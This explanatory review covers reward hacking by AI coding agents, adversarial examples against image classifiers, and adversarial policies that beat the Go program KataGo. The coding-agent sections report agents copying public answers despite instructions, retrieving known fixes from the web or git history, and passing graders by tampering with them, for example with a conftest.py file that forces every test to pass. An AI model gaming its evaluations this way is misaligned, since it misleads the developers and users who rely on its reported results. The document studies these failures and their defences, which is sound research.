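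The instructions in these experiments forbade changing the tests. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user just keeps asking for a higher score. The researchers built 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle competitions. The agent's folder contained the public evaluation data with its correct answers, while a second, private set was hidden from the agent. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

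An AI judge found that agents had exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. (The paper gives 462 in its conclusion, but 403 fits its rates for each model family.) GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs and GPT-5.3 Codex in 91.2%. The average was 61.0% for the four GPT models and 27.3% for the five Claude models. Llama 3.3 70B never did it. GPT models usually copied the answers into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them.

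In a task that involved locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. Training on the public answers is easier to defend than copying them, because the default instructions did not forbid it and people ordinarily train on all the labelled data available. Copying the answers produces no method that could work on new data.

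The first exploit came earlier under pressure than with polite requests. It appeared at about round 20 with polite requests, round 4 with insistent ones and about round 12 with insults. Each level had only 12 runs, so the difference between polite and insistent users is suggestive at best, and the result for insults may be chance.

### Looking up a known fix

SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public tasks based on past changes to real software, so the official solutions are often online. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool and trains its own models, checked how often agents used them. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an AI auditor read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without seeing which had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved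 the fix rather than worked it out. In 57% of all attempts the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found it in the project's git history. Cursor used a copy of the benchmark from before a repair that removed that history.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial reason to prefer its private benchmark, but it published a result that made its own model look worst.

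Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the tasks counted in the 63% without retrieving the fix. It retrieved the fix on about 55 of every 100 tasks but lost only 14 successes per 100 when Cursor closed the leaks, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those 55 anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another leading model, which had copied official solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Agents may look up an answer because it is easier, even when they don't need it.

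### Whether stronger models cheat more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit evaluations more. In the public-score study, the models that did best on private data also tended to exploit the public answers most, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, closing the leaks lowered scores more for later Claude models: by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, all at maximum effort. OpenAI's models did not show this pattern, with scores falling 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5.

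On SpecBench, however, stronger models had smaller gaps. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but found no clear trend over time across all developers. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, though Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A stronger model can solve more problems honestly, so it needs fewer shortcuts, but it is also better at finding shortcuts. The problems in SpecBench and most of those in EvilGenie have honest solutions, so greater ability reduces the need to cheat. The problems in ImpossibleBench have none. Similarly, a user who keeps demanding a higher public score will eventually ask for more than any honest method can deliver.

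The contrast between developers suggests that differences in training also matter. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts (about 5%). In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8, an earlier model, looked up fixes in 57% of its attempts. The comparison is rough because the tasks and instructions differed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each stronger model cheats more.

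### Searching a benchmark for flaws

Benchmark designers can look for shortcuts before agents find them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI agent that automates this search. It works out how a benchmark runs and grades solutions, checks for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The flaws include answers the agent can access, a checker that relies on output the agent can alter, and an AI judge that follows instructions hidden in a solution.

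BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. SWE-bench, for instance, restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files that the agent has added. Its testing software automatically loads any file called conftest.py, so an agent can add nine lines there that change every result to a pass. These exploits show that agents could pass without doing the task, but they don't measure how often agents do so.

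Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. This second search is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the specific defence being tested. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repair and attack, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two, WebArena and OSWorld. Repairs to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench did not last. Wang and colleagues blame designs that let the agent interfere with the checker, and such designs need rebuilding rather than patching. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same coding agent, Claude Code, also powered both the attacks and the repairs.

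A secure checker may still test too little, so *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents' solutions that had already passed. For each one, another AI agent looked for a requirement that the solution might violate and wrote a new test for it. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the original solution failed it, and a second AI agent agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour.

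| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% |

DeepSWE dominates the total, and without it the share is 18.6%. These figures are not cheating rates, because they include solutions that missed an unusual case as well as solutions that gamed the tests. In one example of gaming, the test checked only that a compressed file had become smaller, and the solution passed by cutting off the end of the file, which ruined it.

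The verdicts also depend on how strictly an auditor reads the task description. A cheaper version of TestJack audited up to three solutions per task and ran the resulting tests on all the other solutions. It found 72.4% of the failures that the full audit did, at about 15% of the cost. The full audit had accepted about half of the solutions that the cheaper version rejected, and these disagreements came mainly from vague task descriptions.

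### What the remedies achieved

Hiding the tests works well against cheating that depends on seeing them. On ImpossibleBench, it reduced the cheating rate to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original tasks, but it didn't stop cheating that didn't involve editing tests.

Showing the agent a wider range of tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points. SWE-ABS, an existing method that strengthens tests before seeing any solutions, caught only 9.9% of the failures that TestJack's full audit found on three benchmarks.

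Another option is to vary the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes graders that change the values in public tests, such as account balances in tests for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. A program that has stored the published answers fails, while a correct one still passes. Changing the values does not help with requirements that no version of the test checks.

Blocking internet access keeps agents from looking up known answers, but the grading must also be protected from tampering. Dan and colleagues note that in the original SWE-bench Pro set-up, an agent could get full marks without touching the code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". When the network was closed, some agents forged software packages that the tests relied on. The new version therefore extracts only the agent's changes to the code and tests them in a clean copy of the environment.

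Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy and sometimes work very well. On ImpossibleBench's short problems, telling models to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Strict wording made much less difference on the larger software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under looser wording. In the public-score study, forbidding any use of the public answers reduced exploitation from all 12 test runs to one. With a milder reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test set, exploitation still occurred in nine runs.

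Asking an agent to review its own work for hacking was less reliable. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a 15% chance of a review after each round reduced hacking on GPU tasks from 78.5% to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not help, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit was noise.

Human review can correct faulty tests, which no instruction to the agent can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, including some whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. For the new version, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking 200 tasks that AI audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. They rejected the alleged fault in 45 of them. Whenever they rewrote a task description, another engineer who had not seen the official solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. This much review is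 practical for a benchmark that many developers will use, but much harder for the code that agents write every day, which can run to tens of thousands of lines for a single program.

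## Image classifiers and inputs built to fool them

Researchers look for flaws in image classifiers on purpose, whereas coding agents usually come across flaws in tests while trying to pass them. Researchers can also define their search exactly. They take a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and change its colour values so slightly that a person would still give it the same label. If the classifier gives the changed image a different label, that image is an adversarial example.

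CIFAR-10's test set remained a useful measure through a decade of ordinary reuse, but a high score on it doesn't show that a classifier can withstand a search for inputs that fool it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the network's accuracy falls to 0.0%.

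Let x be the image, y its correct label and δ the change. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.

For CIFAR-10, each pixel value can usually change by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst allowed change.

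### Why small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker can lower every input that has a positive weight by ε and raise every other input by ε. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 8/255, and together they reduce it by

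3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96.

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. The typical effect would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the effect of a deliberate attack. Random noise would therefore almost never change the classification of a cat picture with a score of 0.5, but a deliberate attack easily could. The gap widens as images get larger, because the effect of a deliberate attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with its square root.

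In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recount an argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because neural networks, though not linear, behave in a largely linear way. An attacker can use the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each input value, to decide which way to change that value. A one-step attack moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε.

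### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training trains the classifier on the images that an attack finds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as a min–max problem: choose the network's weights θ to

minimise the average over images of [the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

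1. Take a batch of training images and shift each one to a random starting point within the limit of 8.
2. Move every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, seven times, pulling back any value that has moved more than 8.
3. Work out how the loss on these altered images depends on the network's weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem justifies the third stage if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. They also attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points and always reached similar losses. This suggests that the attack gets close to the worst case, though a rare change to an image could still produce a much higher loss.

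Adversarial training makes a linear classifier keep strong signals and discard weak ones that a small change can reverse. Suppose two inputs to the classifier have positive weights, and in a picture of a cat their values are 0.20 and 0.01 above average. An ordinary training step would raise both weights in proportion to these values. In adversarial training, the attack first subtracts 0.03 from each value, leaving 0.17 and −0.02, so the step raises the first weight and lowers the second.

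Weak signals can still help classify ordinary photographs, so discarding them can lower accuracy. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under their strongest attack, it labelled 45.8% correctly. Networks that were too small learned nothing useful from this training and gave every image the same label.

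### When the training attack is too weak

The attack used in training is a proxy for the true worst case, and one that takes little compute can fail badly. Many researchers have tried to save computing time by training on one-step attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way with a perturbation limit of 12 learned to resist only the attack it trained on. Its accuracy was 80.23% on unaltered images but 0.00% against stronger attacks.

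Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen in one run and not the next. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast training recipe avoided the collapse only half the time. After the researchers added a guard against it, all four runs avoided the collapse, with a robust accuracy of 50.45%. Four runs are too few to show that the guard always works.

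Training against stronger attacks has a milder problem, known as robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after some point, further training kept lowering the loss on attacked training images but raised it on attacked test images. In one case, using an earlier copy of the network cut the error on attacked test images from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry's team did as well as the best methods that had been published since. Testing on held-out images reveals robust overfitting if those images are attacked too.

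### Defences that passed their authors' tests

A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

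Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of it. Against defences that alter images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

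These attacks were adaptive, and by 2020 almost all researchers who proposed a new defence also ran adaptive tests on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all 13 defences they selected. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack for four defences from the two studies.

| Defence | Authors' figure | After a new attack | Attack by |
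|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8 | 0.0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all both did worse than adversarial training alone. This is probably because gradient masking also weakens the attack used during training, so the network is never trained on the examples it needs.

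k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which signals survive, so the loss jumps between many small plateaus and the gradient at any one point is useless. The defence's authors had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and needed only 100 steps. Another defence passed its scores through log(exp(y)), which equals y but makes the computed gradients unstable. Removing this pointless step broke the defence.

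Other defences try to detect altered images rather than label them correctly. One flagged images whose scores changed unusually under random noise, with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, even under noise. The classifier mislabelled every one of these images, and the detector caught none of them.

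The original tests misled people partly because researchers reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to each new defence. Favouring defences that scored well probably made this worse, because masking the gradient is an easy way to raise a defence's score against a fixed attack.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking. For example, a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to use the list as a pass-or-fail test, and that some defences with masked gradients passed.

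AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, has made evaluations more reliable. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining the results for each image matters because, if two attacks each fool a different half of the images, testing with either one alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, when the true figure is zero.

Even AutoAttack can be too weak for an unusual defence. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training, seemed to raise the record on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack then reduced its score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, RobustBench shows MeanSparse falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, again below the unmodified network, which scored 42.66%. The higher CIFAR-10 figure still appears in later work, such as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

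Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that defences for language models have begun to repeat this pattern of confident claims that fail when retested (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*).

### What a certificate covers

A certified defence proves that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, rather than relying on a list of failed attacks. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce under any allowed change. RobustBench lists a network of this kind with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The strongest attacks reduce the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. No network trained only against attacks offers that certainty, but this one labels just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

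Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that cannot alter this answer as

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(share of the top class) − Φ⁻¹(share of the runner-up)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The shares include a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

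Suppose σ is 0.25, at least 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "horse", and at most 10% as any other class. Then r = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. This is the limit on the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 gives a total of 1.74, more than five times the certified amount. If the change is spread evenly, the certificate covers only about 1.5 levels per colour value instead of 8. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified changes are typically smaller than the changes people fail to notice.

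A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that always answers "horse" never changes its answer, so every image gets a certificate, but it labels only a tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the classifier mislabels it, that wrong answer can be certified too. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting a certificate only when the classifier's answer is correct, but a company that uses the classifier does not know the correct labels.

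A certificate's proof covers only the kind of change it assumes, which usually excludes rotating or shifting the picture. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. Their warning that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security" is fair for a user who takes one as proof that an image is safe. But as a measurement of a classifier, a certificate is still the only kind of result in this section that a better attack cannot overturn.

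### Robust accuracy since 2017

The highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from adversarial training, which provides no certificates. The table shows successive RobustBench records, in per cent, for perturbations of up to 8/255. Each accuracy is measured under the strongest attack known for that network.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04 | 87.14 |
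| 2019 | 59.53 | 89.69 |
| 2020 | 65.87 | 91.10 |
| 2021 | 66.56 | 92.23 |
| 2023 | 71.07 | 93.27 |
| 2024 | 73.71 | 93.68 |

The 2017 network came from Mądry's team, who had measured 45.8% robust accuracy on a similar network, so years of better attacks have lowered their figure by less than two points. Robust accuracy rose by 15 points in the first two years and by 14 in the next five. The 2024 record was still first on the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

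Defended networks have also become more accurate on unaltered images, but they still trail ordinary networks. Bunzel compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones. On average, the defended networks scored 12.0 points below the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The second comparison is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy.

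### How far more computing power could go

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

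The formula was useful at a scale small enough to test. It suggested that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about a point higher. But coming close to the 90% limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the record network. An extrapolation across nearly nine powers of ten is very uncertain, and this one assumes the same training method and type of network. It is stronger evidence that this method has become impractical to scale than that the 90% limit is real.

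Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network, and got about 64% right. If people also correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

This comparison favours people, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the human judges. The sample was also very small, with only three judges, all from the team. But the study did find a fault in the benchmark. The judges could no longer reliably recognise the original object in 727 of the images, and in 39% of these the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer. The limit of 8/255 is itself a proxy for "looks the same to a person", and a strong enough attack finds the images where that proxy fails. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises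 to 79.49%.

### Maximising a class score

An attack on the record network can produce a recognisable animal of another kind, whereas an attack on an ordinary network leaves the picture looking unchanged. The linear example suggests that this happens because adversarial training removes the weak signals that an attacker could reverse with small changes to the picture. Raising the score for "bird" then requires changing features that people also associate with birds.

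Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate pictures in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They sampled a starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the chosen class, then used gradient ascent to maximise the classifier's score for that class. With an adversarially trained classifier, this usually produced a recognisable picture of the class. With an ordinary classifier, the same search produces changes that *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes as "imperceptible and meaningless".

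The adversarially trained classifier was a much better objective to maximise than ordinary networks, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only 45%, at a time when ordinary networks reached about 78%.

The generated pictures also exposed a flaw in the Inception Score, a proxy for picture quality that rewards pictures another classifier labels confidently. On ImageNet, the new method scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. But it did much worse on a second measure, which compares generated pictures with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being adversarial examples, which often carry over from one classifier to another and so tend to get confident labels.

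Adversarial training does not remove every shortcut. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras and used it to turn images of one into the other, but one version changed the background instead of the animal. Grass and savannah are strong signals that a change of 8/255 in pixel values cannot reverse, so training against such small changes does not teach a network to ignore them.

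## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

Researchers have repeatedly trained weak Go programs that beat one of the strongest. This may be surprising, because the best Go programs play far better than any person and an opponent can only place one stone per turn, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel of a photograph at once.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. An opponent who fills the last liberty captures the whole group, so losing a large group can decide the game.

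KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself. Given a board position, its neural network assigns a probability to each next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, using the probabilities to decide which to explore and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much it searches. A network from December 2023 needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than the best human players.

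KataGo's estimated chance of winning is a proxy for the result of the game, and its search favours moves that raise that estimate. KataGo trains by playing itself, which makes the estimate accurate for positions that come up in those games. An opponent can try to steer the game towards other positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect a Go program to withstand attacks by weak opponents. The program is far more skilled than its opponent, and the opponent has few legal moves. Playing well and resisting attack don't fundamentally conflict in Go, whereas defended image classifiers lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. Self-play also resembles adversarial training, since each side tries to beat the other. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

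### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not see the network's weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

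The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones around the board, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

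Repeating the training against the corrected version of KataGo produced a very different attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website for the research, describes it. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

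This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a clearly superhuman setting. The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs, so its wins reveal a specific weakness in KataGo rather than greater skill.

People can also exploit the weakness without computer help. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. The weakness is not limited to KataGo, since other players have used the same trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

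### Training on positions from the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added hand-made positions to its self-play training in which the cyclic attack was already under way. At first 0.08% of games started from these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This mild form of adversarial training stopped the original attacker.

The defence did not stop an adaptive attack. Tseng and colleagues found that further training against the defended program raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defended program. The new attack differed only slightly from the old one.

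Another attacker, trained from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic trick, found a different weakness. KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, in a position where it would normally take one stone back. A rule against repeating earlier positions made that recapture illegal, which let a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survive. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The failure is odd because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

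The attacker's own training also had a proxy problem. Games that reached a 900-move limit were scored as wins or losses from the unfinished board, and the attacker learned to prolong games to that limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was stalling in positions it would lose if play continued. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and penalising them more than any ordinary loss cut it to zero.

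In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training games. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May network. The retrained attacker learned to make KataGo build a larger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. A person copying this attack beat the December network with the same number of visits on the third attempt.

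### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each patch stops only the attacks it has seen, a defender might keep finding new attacks and patching them until none are left. This is iterated adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
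2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker until it wins again or the compute budget runs out.

Each defender soon won over 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier attackers. After nine rounds, the final defender was still superhuman, though slightly weaker at ordinary Go than the original network.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never seen the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used for the final defender. Like the attackers in the nine rounds, it used a cyclic attack. Those earlier attackers mainly varied the size, shape and position of the inside group. A person who knew how to beat one of these attackers could almost certainly beat them all, but the defenders had to learn nearly every variation separately.

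Poor attacks can make a defence seem to work, as they have with image classifiers. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their defenders at 16 or more visits, but the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even when they searched much more.

### What the compute figures compare

The 5% figure makes attacking sound cheaper than it was. Tseng and colleagues measure compute in GPU-days, meaning one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The new attacker took 1,401 GPU-days and the final defender 28,296, but most of the defender's total had gone into learning Go in the first place:

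| Part of the defender's total | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Training the original KataGo network | 21,681 |
| Training the original cyclic attacker | 2,223 |
| Training the next eight attackers | 4,109 |
| Training the defender in all nine rounds | 282 |

The defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, the sum of the last three rows. The new attacker took 21% of that, so the attacker still has a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than 20 to 1. The 8% figure for the hand-made positions has the same problem, because those positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's training games.

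Learning to beat known attackers took much less compute than finding new attacks to train on. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine attackers that followed took 5,114, or 18 times as much. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers, they could generate a new attack for every batch of pictures in seven steps. The Go defender trained against only nine attackers, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training would fail with thousands.

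### How far more search helps

A program that misjudges a position might still correct the error by searching further ahead. The table shows how often attackers won when the defender searched less and when it searched more. The attackers always used 600 visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
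| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but not enough to make it safe. The May 2024 network lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many as it needed for superhuman play. The original network lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which took over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

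Search depth grows much more slowly than the number of visits. If only two moves were worth considering at each turn, looking one move further ahead would double the number of positions. Going from 4,096 visits to 65,536 would then add only four moves. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's fatal mistake can come many moves before the capture. A search that stops short of the capture relies on the network's estimates, which are wrong about rings.

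The gift attack depends on a short, fixed sequence of moves, so a deeper search usually finds the danger, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits. The new attacker's win rate after nine rounds also collapsed with more search, a success for the defence. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512, so other attacks carry over to deep searches.

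### Is the network design to blame?

KataGo's developer suggested that the fault might come from KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information mainly from neighbouring points, so the network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for a ring stretching across the board. A transformer can compare distant points directly.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, entirely through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. A retrained version of the cyclic attacker won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the program plays about as well as the best humans. Even the original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

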